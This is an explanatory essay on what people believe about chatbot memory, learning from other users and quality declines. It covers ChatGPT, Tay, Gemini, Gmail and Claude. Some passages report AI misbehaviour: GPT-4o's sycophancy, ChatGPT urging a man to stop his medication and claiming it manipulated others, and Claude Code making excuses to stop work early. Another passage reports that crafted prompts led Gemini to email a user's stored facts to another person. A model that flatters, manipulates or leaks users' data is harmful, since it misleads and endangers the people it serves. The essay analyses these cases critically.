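Users had complained about the same problem. In *CRITICAL PRIVACY BUG*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes deleting a detailed personal profile from ChatGPT's settings and telling the chatbot to erase everything. ChatGPT still brought up the deleted details in new chats, and listed them all again when the user asked it to audit its memory. The user blames a "server-side cache", but this is a guess, since they couldn't see OpenAI's servers.

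The user may have been seeing ChatGPT's normal behaviour, since deleting a saved memory doesn't delete the original chat, which ChatGPT can still use. Asking it to print everything it remembers creates another chat containing the same details. The post mentions deleting memories but not the chats they came from, so this explanation remains possible.

The similar claim in an April 2026 CJR article comes from a different source, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Bogen made the observation in July 2025, almost a year before ChatGPT got its current memory system, so it is not evidence of a new fault.

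*FORGETMENOT* is the only one of these audits that tested deletion. Facts came back even after the researchers had also deleted the chats, which makes the complaints more believable, but the results can't show why this happened in any particular user's account.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users* quotes a person whose whole list of saved memories went blank after ChatGPT tried to add a recipe. A blank list doesn't prove that the information is gone, because the list may not show everything ChatGPT has stored.

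### Mistaken expectations in ordinary chats

Audits of memory show what a product did, but not what its users expected. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* offers some evidence of users' expectations from chat logs, some of which appeared earlier alongside the interviews. The logs come from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with a chatbot that was free to people who agreed to share their chats. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's models but had no user accounts, web search or memory of earlier conversations, so the researchers could be sure that anyone who relied on those features was mistaken.

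The researchers examined 500 randomly chosen English-language conversations about the programming language Python. In 20 of them, the user seemed to expect the chatbot to open a web page or know what was on it. In four, the user seemed to assume that it remembered another conversation. One of these users asked it to redo "the previous programming problem you solved" with the answers in dollars and cents. Another user told it to clear the page, perhaps believing that this was a command.

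The counts are uncertain because people sometimes type impossible requests just to see what will happen. When three more researchers labelled a sample of the conversations, their agreement with the original labels was between 0.43 and 0.50, on a scale where 0.8 or more counts as strong.

Many of the same requests would be reasonable in ChatGPT today, which can search the web and refer to earlier chats. Someone who learned what to expect from one chatbot could easily be wrong about another that looks similar.

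A mistaken belief shows up in chat logs only when it leads someone to write an unusual message. A person who thinks correcting the chatbot will teach it permanently types the same correction as someone who only wants a better answer. Four cases in 500 are therefore weak evidence of how many people misunderstood the chatbot's memory.

### Which beliefs outsiders can check

The belief that a chatbot remembers only the current conversation was wrong for all five products in mid-2026, at least with memory on. The records support the belief that ChatGPT writes its own notes about people. They also give users good reason to doubt that the memory page is complete or that the delete button works immediately. The belief that chatbots never forget is too strong, because deletion greatly reduced what Claude revealed.

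None of this work tested whether a chatbot reveals one user's secrets to a stranger, since Jarin and colleagues questioned each account about its own invented user. They did find that Gemini could pass stored information to another person by email. In a demonstration with prompts designed to draw out stored facts, its emails included details that nobody had mentioned in the current chat, and 59 of the 83 facts reached the recipient at least once. The facts came from one user's stored information, and the model's weights did not have to change.

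The audits can't establish whether a particular chat entered training. The files that Dash and colleagues describe contain conversations, shared links and ratings, but no list of the training runs that used them. If a chatbot recalls a fact in the user's own account, the fact may have come from product memory rather than training.

A better test would be to put a unique sentence in many chats, wait for a new model, and ask it about the sentence from an unconnected account. If the model repeated the sentence, and it had not appeared anywhere else, the company had probably trained on the chats. If the model did not repeat it, the company might have excluded the chats, or the model might have trained on them without memorising the sentence. An outsider could therefore catch a company training on chats it had promised to exclude, but could not confirm that it had kept its promise.

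## Incidents and rumours about learning from other users

The questions in the audits were mainly about each account's own user. Several well-known incidents and viral posts concern whether a chatbot picks up one person's words and repeats them to someone else.

### Tay and "repeat after me"

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as a chatbot that talked like an American aged 18 to 24. According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft said that Tay would become smarter as more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to tailor its replies to particular users. Within a day, Tay had posted praise of Hitler and called feminism a cancer. According to Neff and Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016), Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours, reactivated it a week later and quickly withdrew it again.

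The headline of The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) gives the popular explanation, but the article is more careful. It reports a search through Tay's more than 96,000 tweets and concludes that many of the nastiest were copies. A user typed "repeat after me" and a sentence, and Tay posted the sentence. This involves no learning, because the words are already in the message Tay is answering.

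Other offensive tweets did not come from this function. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. The Verge took such replies as a sign that Tay was learning from some of the abuse. They could also have come from the public data that Microsoft used to build Tay before the launch. Within 15 hours, Tay both condemned feminism and said it loved feminism.

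Microsoft's statements don't settle whether Tay learned from users. The company told Business Insider that some of Tay's replies were inappropriate "as it learns", but in a different statement, quoted in Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, it accused users of abusing Tay's "commenting skills". In its later apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not say what the vulnerability was.

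Neff and Nagy write that Tay and XiaoIce, the Chinese chatbot on which Microsoft based Tay, could store conversations, search them for similar exchanges and rank possible replies. Such a system could reuse one person's phrase in a reply to another without retraining, so Tay may have learned from its users in a way that today's main chatbots do not. A 2019 IEEE Spectrum account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, attributes Tay's tweets to both the repeat function and learning from users. None of these accounts gives the number of tweets from each source, so although many of the worst were copied, the share of the rest that came from learning is unknown.

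Neff and Nagy also collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and found two broad reactions: some people saw Tay as a victim that Twitter had corrupted, and others saw it as a threat, often referring to the Terminator films. They chose tweets that commented on Tay's behaviour and don't report how many fell into each group, so the sample can't show how common either view was. Both views draw attention away from Microsoft's decision to release a chatbot that would publish whatever a stranger dictated, though some critics blamed the design at the time.

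Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, avoided politics and religion and left the conversation if a user kept raising them. Such restrictions block offensive replies whatever their cause, so they don't show which cause contributed more to Tay's.

### Strangers' titles in the sidebar

On 20 March 2023 some ChatGPT users did see the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. Engadget's *OpenAI says a bug leaked sensitive ChatGPT user data* reports that a user managed to "exploit a bug" to call up the titles, but according to OpenAI, users could see them without exploiting anything.

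OpenAI traced the fault to the software that fetched account information from a cache, a fast temporary store that saves the servers from querying the main database each time. Requests to the cache shared a pool of connections, and answers came back in the order of the requests. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the next request on that connection could receive the leftover answer. This usually caused an error, but sometimes the answer was the type of data the new request expected, and the software displayed it as if it belonged to the second user. Early that morning, a change OpenAI made to its server had sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

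The first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in someone else's history. The fault may have exposed payment details, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, corrected the fault and added a check that data from the cache matches the user requesting it.

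The language model was not involved in moving the titles between accounts, so refusing to let OpenAI train on a conversation would not have protected its title.

### Samsung's source code

*Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) reports that a few weeks later, Samsung found three cases of engineers in its Device Solution division uploading sensitive company information to ChatGPT. On 1 May the company told staff that it was banning such tools. In the memo, it warned that text on outside servers is difficult to retrieve and delete and could be disclosed to other users, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Japan Times (2023). In an internal survey, 65 per cent of respondents had called the tools a security risk. Staff who broke the rules could lose their jobs, Fortune (2023) reported.

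Samsung was right about storage, and its code could also have reached other users through later training, a break-in or a fault like the one in March. But none of these reports identifies another ChatGPT user who received the code.

The word "leak" can mean either that the code left the company or that it reached an outsider who should not have seen it. OECD's *Samsung Data Leak Caused by Employee Use of Generative AI Tools* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states that the uploads resulted in a data leak, but the only exposure it specifies is storage on servers outside Samsung's control. A reader could easily take this entry as proof that ChatGPT passes secrets from one customer to another.

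Samsung described its ban as temporary while it created a secure environment for these tools, according to IBTimes UK's *Samsung bans use of AI tools like ChatGPT over security concerns*. It was also reportedly building its own tools for translation, summaries and programming. In-house tools suit Samsung's problem because code entered into a tool on the company's own servers stays in the company, whether or not anyone trains a model on it.

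Leow (2023), in *Samsung Bans Generative AI Tools Like ChatGPT After Employees Confide In Bot*, reports that Amazon warned its engineers in January 2023 not to share secrets with ChatGPT after learning how well the chatbot answered the company's job interview questions. Good answers are weak evidence that the model had been trained on anything confidential, because programming interview questions are common on public websites and a model that can write code can also answer questions that were not in its training data. An answer containing a detail that existed only in employees' chats would be better evidence.

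### A declaration that Meta ignored

In September 2024 a post headed "Goodbye Meta AI" spread across Instagram and Facebook. It stated that the poster did not permit Meta, which owns both platforms, to use their data or photos, and warned that anyone who failed to post it would be assumed to consent. More than 600,000 people shared it, including the actor James McAvoy, according to the BBC's *James McAvoy and Tom Brady fall for 'Goodbye Meta AI' hoax*. Meta told the BBC that sharing the post did not count as a valid objection.

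People who shared the text were right that Meta was training AI on users' posts. According to Time, the company had said a year earlier that it used public Facebook and Instagram posts, including photos, but not private posts or messages between friends. But they were wrong to think that a public statement could change their account settings or the terms they had accepted. If their account was public, Meta could train on the statement too. Similar declarations had circulated on Facebook since at least 2012.

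Some of the corrections were misleading too. The BBC told readers that Facebook and Instagram users could opt out in their account settings. But Time explained that Meta had offered an opt-out to users in Europe because of the law there, and had not notified users in the United States, India or Australia. The fact-check that Good Morning America cited also described an objection form for people in Europe. An American who followed the BBC's advice probably would not have found the setting. The closest alternative was to make the account private, which a Meta spokesperson said would reduce the risk.

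Griffin (2024), in *What happens when you re-post the ‘Goodbye Meta AI’ disclaimer*, adds that even the real ways to object might not change anything. The post could most harm Europeans who shared it and then saw no need to fill in the form, but none of these reports includes a count of them.

### Gmail's "smart features"

In November 2025 the technology YouTuber Dave Jones warned on X that Gmail had automatically opted people in to AI training on their private messages and attachments. The post had an audience of 7.9 million, according to PPC Land. The security company Malwarebytes published a similar warning. On 21 November Google replied that it had not changed anyone's settings, that the features in question had existed for years, and that it did not use Gmail content to train Gemini. BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models* reproduces the reply.

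The confusion came largely from a sentence on Google's help page, which says that people who turn on smart features agree to let Gmail, Chat and Meet "use your content and activity" to personalise their experience. Google uses content in this way when it sorts mail into categories or suggests the next few words of a message, and neither requires training Gemini on that content. TechSpot explains that Jones and Malwarebytes read the wording as permission for such training.

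The settings were older than Gemini. 9to5Google (2020) described them when Google was about to ask users whether to keep the features. But Google had recently rewritten the settings' text and made it more prominent, while adding Gemini to many of its products. Malwarebytes' *[Correction] Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power “smart features”* (2025) says that Malwarebytes contributed to "a perfect storm of misunderstanding". The corrected article still tells readers to switch off both settings or "AI training may continue".

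The correction did not settle whether the features were opt-in. Google described them that way, but some users reported finding them already on. Google also said it had not changed any settings, but a setting may have been on for years without the user noticing.

Google later explained more clearly the difference between data Gemini looks up and data Google trains on. In January 2026 it introduced Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that lets the Gemini app look things up in a user's Gmail and photos. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives the example of asking for the licence plate number of the family minivan, which Gemini finds in a photo and includes in its reply. Google does not train directly on the photo or the inbox, but it trains on prompts and replies after taking steps to filter or obscure personal data.

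The rumour was wrong about the inbox, but what someone asks the Gemini app about an email can be used for training, and a reply may repeat part of the email. Google's assurance about such replies depends on the filter working.

A different rule applies to the Gemini tools inside Gmail. Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* states that these tools do not use people's content to train generative models. Google's *Here’s how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026) adds that Gemini in Gmail does not keep the data after finishing a task. Two products with the same name can therefore process the same email under different rules. The only evidence users have for these practices is Google's own statements.

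A lawsuit over Gemini's access to Gmail, Chat and Meet has not established how Google handled the plaintiffs' data either, because it was dismissed for not adequately alleging an injury. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) reports that the federal judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026. According to Inside Class Actions, the plaintiffs described what Gemini was able to do but gave no facts showing that it had accessed or used their data. MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026) notes that the judge allowed them to amend their complaint.

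### Chatbots that users thought they had awakened

Some people believe that their own conversations woke a lasting personality in ChatGPT. In May 2025 Rolling Stone described a mechanic in Idaho who had started using ChatGPT for help at work. His wife said the chatbot told him his questions had ignited a spark and brought it to life, and gave him the title "spark bearer".

Another man in the same article had asked ChatGPT to behave more like a person. The chatbot took a name from Greek mythology, and this character kept returning even where he had told ChatGPT to ignore earlier conversations. He said that he deleted his saved memories and chat history, opened a new chat and typed a greeting, and the character answered using the same name.

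A persona can persist without any change to the model's weights. Product memory and saved custom instructions can both carry a name and a way of speaking into every new chat. Deletion may also take time to have its full effect, as the 2026 audit of five chatbots found. Without a record of what was in the context when the man typed his greeting, nobody can say which of these applied. The personality persisted across his chats, but it was tied to his account, so a stranger who opened ChatGPT would not have seen it.

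In June 2025 the New York Times reported on a Manhattan accountant who had asked ChatGPT about the theory that reality is a simulation. The replies encouraged him to believe it and advised him to stop taking prescribed medicines. When he challenged the chatbot, it wrote that it had manipulated him and 12 other people, and that it was undergoing a moral reformation. He came to believe that the AI was sentient and that he had to stop OpenAI from removing its new morality.

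ChatGPT had no way to count 12 other victims. Its context held the man's conversation and whatever the product had stored about him, and its weights did not change while he argued with it. The confession and the reform were text that fit the story he and the chatbot had been developing. The man got much of this theory from the chatbot.

Two strangers' chatbots can describe an awakening in nearly the same words because they share the same weights, or because people copy prompts from one another online. The strangers may instead take the similarity as confirmation that one being is speaking to both of them. Shared weights can also explain some apparent leaks.

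The Rolling Stone and New York Times articles show that a chatbot's statements about itself can persuade people and affect what they do next. They can't show how common such beliefs are, because both publications chose striking cases.

### Why a chatbot's account of its learning is weak evidence

Chatbots made false statements about their own learning long before ChatGPT. On the blog Ftrain, a writer describes asking Microsoft's chatbot Tay which database it used. Tay replied that it could learn only by talking with humans. Microsoft had built it with public data and, as Neff and Nagy mention, had trained it partly on repartee from improvisational comedians.

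A modern chatbot generates statements about its training the same way it generates any other reply. It does not consult the developer's training records unless someone has given it access. Its weights reflect what people wrote about AI before its training data ended, including science fiction and descriptions of older systems like Tay.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. A chatbot asked what it has learned from other people is more likely to list lessons than to object to the question. Training on users' ratings can strengthen this tendency to agree, and OpenAI partly blamed such training for the flattering version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in April 2025. Asking again doesn't help much, because the chatbot will often repeat the mistake.

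Reporters also ask chatbots about their origins. Fortune (2025) reported that the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah had questioned one of Meta's AI characters, and it quoted such characters on how Meta had made them. Their answers might have been true, but only Meta's staff or records could confirm them.

Some evidence suggests that models can report on their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, inserted the internal pattern for a concept into Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best models identified the concept in about a fifth of trials. Even if models could do this reliably, they would be reporting on what happens inside them during a reply, which would not reveal whose chats the developer had used in training.

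A chatbot's description of its memory is more useful when its context contains accurate information, such as a current help page it has just fetched. The answer can then be as good as the page, although the user would do better to read the page directly. A chatbot's answers can also show that information from a deleted chat survived somewhere, even if the chatbot invents the explanation of where. For example, it might name an unusual illness that the user mentioned only in that chat.

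### Private chats and memorisation

The popular fear that chatbots could reveal personal information has a technical basis. Researchers have made language models reproduce passages from their training data, some of which contained people's names and contact details. A team led by Nicholas Carlini did this with an early OpenAI model in 2021, and a team led by Milad Nasr did it with ChatGPT in 2023. Larger models tend to memorise more of their training data.

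A private chat could resurface this way only if its sensitive part ended up in the training data, the model memorised it and another person's prompt drew it out. Removing personal details and duplicate passages from the data makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

None of the incidents from Tay to the Gmail rumour is a confirmed case of a private chat resurfacing through memorisation. This is limited reassurance, because such cases would be hard to confirm. Researchers can recognise memorised web text by finding the original online, but they have no collection of private chats to compare with a model's output. The person who wrote the chat could recognise it, but only if they saw the reply a stranger received.

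### Different causes, different remedies

The table sorts the cases by their best-supported cause. People who mistake the cause may use a setting that doesn't fix their problem, or overlook the decision that led to it.

| Cause | Case | What a wrong diagnosis hides |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault | Chat titles, 2023 | The missing check on whose data the cache had returned |
| Repeat function, with an unknown amount of learning | Tay, 2016 | Microsoft's choice to let strangers dictate public posts |
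| Storage on outside servers | Samsung, 2023 | How long the provider keeps the code and who can open it |
| Training on publicly shared text | "Goodbye Meta AI", 2024 | Which countries' users have a real way to object |
| Unclear wording of settings | Gmail, 2025 | Whether the features were on by default, and the separate rule for the Gemini app |
| Invention by the model, sometimes kept going by product memory | Awakened chatbots, 2025 | The stored notes or instructions that bring a persona back |

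Debunking a rumour can create a new false belief if it goes further than the evidence. Someone who learns that Google does not train Gemini on Gmail might conclude that Google does not train on anything they type. If they then paste an email into the Gemini app with "Keep Activity" on, Google may use its text for training.

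## User reports that a chatbot has changed

Interviewers and pollsters have seldom asked people why they think a chatbot's behaviour changes, but many users have offered explanations unprompted. In July, Grush (2026) complained in *I used to love Claude* that Claude had become harder to work with over the previous few weeks. He said it often misread his intent and treated his questions as more sinister than they were. He joked that Claude might be sick of his pointless questions, though the article's full title attributes the decline to Claude's latest models. He also found similar complaints on Reddit.

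Grush may be right that Claude had changed, but his impression could have come from a new model, a rewritten system prompt, a stricter filter, a stray note in product memory, or simply a run of questions on awkward subjects. Other users' agreement does little to identify the cause, because people who have noticed nothing wrong rarely join a discussion about it.

### The argument over GPT-4

By July 2023 many enthusiasts were convinced that OpenAI's model GPT-4 had got worse. Some believed that OpenAI had degraded it to save money on computing, which the company denied. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then seemed to confirm that it had got worse. OpenAI let programmers use both the March and June versions of the model, so the researchers could ask both the same questions. These are some of the revised paper's results for GPT-4.

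| What GPT-4 did | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Said correctly whether a number was prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Answered sensitive questions directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Gave an opinion when a survey question asked for one | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Wrote code that passed its tests exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Wrote code that passed once the researchers removed any extra text | 52.0% | 70.0% |
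| Answered questions that required several Wikipedia searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Answered US medical licensing questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

GPT-4 got worse at some tasks and better at others, and some changes are hard to classify as either. For example, it gave fewer direct answers to sensitive questions, which OpenAI may have wanted. Zou, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether the model was getting better or worse in general.

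The two rows about code describe the same programs. In June GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, and the website that the researchers used for testing rejected them. Someone who copied only the code out of a chat would have got better programs than in March, while a company that fed the whole reply into other software would have had a system that no longer worked. Both could have accurately reported how GPT-4 had changed and still contradicted each other.

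The prime number test caused the most argument. In the first version of the paper, every number tested was prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from about 97 per cent for the March version to under 3 per cent for the June version. Fortune (2024) was still repeating these figures the following February. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested both versions on 500 numbers that were not prime. They found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". Neither version did the divisions needed to check, so Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model had changed its usual guess without losing any skill.

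Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do given a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, what it does with a particular prompt. Most capabilities come from the first phase of training. Developers regularly repeat the later tuning, which can change behaviour a great deal.

The revised paper partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism. Half of the numbers it tested were not prime, and the March version still got 84 per cent right, so it was doing more than guessing "prime" every time. The task was easier than theirs, because they had left out numbers with small factors, such as those ending in 0 or 5. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 wrote an average of 638 characters in March, including its working, but only about four in June, enough for a yes or no. Without that instruction, the gap in accuracy was smaller, with 59.6 per cent right in March and 51.0 per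 cent in June.

Most of the decline therefore came from the June version not following an instruction, which fits the distinction between behaviour and capability. Users still got worse answers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it is little comfort that a capability still exists if it now needs a different prompt. People spend a long time finding prompts that work, and an update can make those prompts useless.

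Because both versions of GPT-4 were still available, the study could establish that the model had changed, but not why OpenAI had changed it. Zaharia confirmed that the researchers were not accusing the company of cutting quality to save money.

### The winter break theory

Later that year users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. One theory was that it had learned from human writing that people slow down in December, and that it imitated them when given the date. This is possible in principle, because a system prompt can contain the date.

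Rob Lynch, a developer, tested the theory on GPT-4 Turbo. He gave the model the same programming task with a system prompt that set the date in either May or December, and collected 477 replies for each month. The replies averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December (quoted in Willison, 2023). His t-test indicated that chance would very rarely produce such a difference.

According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, the Harvard researcher Ian Arawjo objected that the lengths of the replies did not follow the bell-shaped distribution that a t-test assumes. He used a different test and found no significant difference. His objection is weaker than it sounds, because with 477 replies in each group a t-test of the averages is usually reliable even if the data are lopsided. But the result is still not solid, since it depends on which of two reasonable tests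 is used.

Even if the effect was real, it couldn't explain much. The December replies were only 5 per cent shorter, and a shorter program may still do the whole task. Lynch also tested only one task, which may not represent others. In February 2024 Fortune reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT should now be much less lazy. That suggests the company took the complaint seriously, but if the winter theory were right, ChatGPT could have improved by February without a repair.

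### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 users noticed a change that OpenAI soon confirmed. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored usage and user reports, and by Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

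OpenAI attributes part of the problem to users' ratings. In this stage of training, the model writes replies, software scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new score reduced the influence of the main one, which had limited flattery. It calls this an early assessment and says other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, may have contributed.

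The belief that users taught ChatGPT to flatter them is partly right. Their ratings contributed, but only through a training run in which OpenAI chose how much weight to give those ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated tests looked good. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later admitted that this was the wrong decision. The testers' vague impression was better evidence than the measurements. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so users who noticed a difference had little to check it against. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a week, far more than any trial could represent.

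### Claude's three faults in 2025

Companies can also wrongly believe that nothing has changed. When users complained in April 2024 that Claude 3 had declined since its launch, Anthropic's Jason Clinton cited the static files and identical servers mentioned earlier, and said the company saw nowhere that "drift could happen" (Willison, 2024). This may have been correct at the time, but serving faults can affect a model's responses even when its weights are frozen.

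Claude had three such faults in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that the first fault, from 5 August, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer contexts. It affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. After that, their later messages tended to go to the same place, so the fault affected some users much more than others.

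The second fault began on 25 August and made unlikely tokens too probable. Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in English answers, and errors appeared in code. The third came from the software that translates the model's calculations into instructions for Google's chips. It could drop the most probable next token from the list of candidates, so the model continued with a less probable one. The same prompt might fail once and work the next time.

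Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also stopped engineers from reading most conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints increased on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to its servers. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the faults.

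Many users suspected instead that Anthropic was deliberately serving a worse model when demand was high. The company replied, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." The faults it described could have produced the symptoms without any such policy, but nobody outside Anthropic can inspect its servers to verify the denial. Users also had some reason for their suspicion. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, on capacity problems for much of July and August. A change meant to balance the load also accidentally made one of the faults worse.

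### Claude Code in 2026

A longer dispute followed in March and April 2026, when users reported that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. According to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's representatives first said the company had made changes to speed up replies and respond to feedback about token use, and had announced them in its list of updates. Some users accused Anthropic of "gaslighting" them, the word critics had used about Instagram's denials of shadowbanning. Many also suspected that Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power.

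In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026), a programmer with unusually good records, had Claude itself analyse 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April. Claude Code read 6.6 files for each one it edited in the early weeks, but only 2.0 by mid-March. The programmer interrupted it 0.9 times per 1,000 actions at first and 5.9 times later. benvanik connects the decline with a change that hid Claude's "thinking", the text a model writes to work through a problem before it replies. Anthropic introduced this change in the week the programmer noticed the trouble.

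The records are good evidence that something about the sessions changed, but poor evidence of the cause. The report's figures show that Claude was reading fewer files by mid-February, weeks before its thinking disappeared from view. The programmer had also gone from running one to three sessions at once to ten or more, across ten projects, and requests rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. More projects and less supervision could alter several of the measurements even if Claude stayed the same. According to the report, a script written to catch Claude's excuses for stopping early went off 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the programmer seems to have written the script because of the trouble. If so, it couldn't have gone off earlier.

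The report also tested the popular belief that Claude gets worse at busy times. After the change, the estimated amount of thinking was 18 per cent lower outside working hours than during them, the opposite of what this belief implies. The report still concluded that thinking depended on load, citing bad hours in the early evening, but anyone who looks at 24 separate hours will usually find a few that fit.

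Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that hiding the thinking affected only the display. Cherny added that Anthropic had begun to let the model decide how long to think in February, and had lowered the default "effort" setting, which also affects how much the model thinks, in early March. So the programmer had good reason to suspect that Claude was thinking less, but had apparently blamed the wrong change.

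Cherny's explanation was incomplete too. On 23 April Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the complaints to three changes:

- **Lower effort.** From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code used medium effort by default instead of high.
- **Lost reasoning.** From 26 March to 10 April, a fault repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier thinking from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude kept working without a record of why it had chosen to do what it was doing.
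- **Shorter text.** From 16 to 20 April, the system prompt told Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions. In one later test, this part of the prompt lowered scores by 3 per cent.

None of these changes affected the weights. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users described very different symptoms depending on when they used the tool and which features they relied on. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the second fault because two unrelated experiments interfered, and one of them hid the fault in most of their sessions. The company has since promised that more of its employees will use the public version.

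Users were right that Claude Code had got worse, but it is still unclear whether they were right to blame scarce computing power. Anthropic says it lowered the effort setting because long waits made the program appear frozen. It also told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. A lower setting saves computing power whatever the motive, so the change alone doesn't show which reason mattered more. Anthropic deliberately lowered the product's default after its own tests had shown slightly less intelligent results, though its statement that it never intentionally degrades its models may be true of the models themselves.

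Outside measurements of the decline need similar care. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 per cent of coding tasks, compared with 51 per cent for the older Opus 4.1. A one-point difference between two models is hardly evidence that Claude Code got much worse in March. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, reported a 47 per cent drop in code quality at his company. That figure is closer to what users described, but it combines defects, security problems and completed tasks, and any of these could change for several reasons.

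### How chance can look like a decline

Anthropic found the first reports in March hard to distinguish from the normal variation in users' feedback. Users' experiences can vary from week to week even when a model hasn't changed. If its success rate stays at 75 per cent and each user gives it ten tasks one week and ten equally difficult ones the next, users will average 7.5 successes a week, but luck will give some of them nine in the first week and six in the second.

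The number of successes in each week follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a weighted coin. Multiplying the probability of each possible first-week score by the probability of a second-week score at least three lower, then adding the results, gives a 9.6 per cent chance of a drop of three or more, or about one user in ten.

Among 10,000 users, about 960 would see such a drop, and about 90 of them would lose five successes or more. Another 960 would see an equally large improvement, but people are less likely to post about a good week. If a tenth of the disappointed users wrote about it, there would be about 96 complaints within a few days. These users would find one another and reasonably feel that they could not all be imagining it. They would have described their results accurately, even though the model had not changed.

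Over 20 weeks, divided into ten separate pairs, 64 per cent of users would see at least one drop of three or more by chance alone. The calculation doesn't account for the fact that people who have had good results tend to try harder tasks, and then fail more often with the same model.

If the model really does get worse, and its success rate falls from 75 to 65 per cent, about 23 per cent of users would see their successes drop by three or more. A company that could count every user's successes would immediately notice the difference between 960 and 2,300 such users. A single user would not notice the change, because a drop of three is common enough in both cases. One person would need about 330 attempts before the change and 330 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of that size with the usual statistical test. Counting angry posts is a poor substitute for counting successes,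 since a popular post can prompt more complaints even when the model hasn't changed.

Some changes, such as Thai characters appearing in the middle of an English sentence, are so unusual that a few examples are enough to suggest a fault. The statistical calculation applies to complaints that a chatbot has become slightly less clever or slightly lazier, where good and bad replies were both common before.

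### What makes a report testable

A user who says Claude is terrible this week may be right, but an engineer can do little with that report. The table lists the details that would help someone else check the claim.

| Detail | What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The day and time, with the time zone, of both good and bad replies | Whether the change coincides with an update or a known fault |
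| Model version | The exact name, the product and the version of the app | Whether only one model or product is affected |
| Prompt | The full text, including files and earlier messages | Whether the same input still gives a poor reply |
| Settings | Effort, web search and any custom instructions | Whether a new default explains the difference |
| Memory state | Whether memory was on, and the result in a chat without it | Whether stored notes about the user are responsible |
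| Repeated trials | How many attempts succeeded and failed, including the good ones | Whether the difference is larger than chance would produce |

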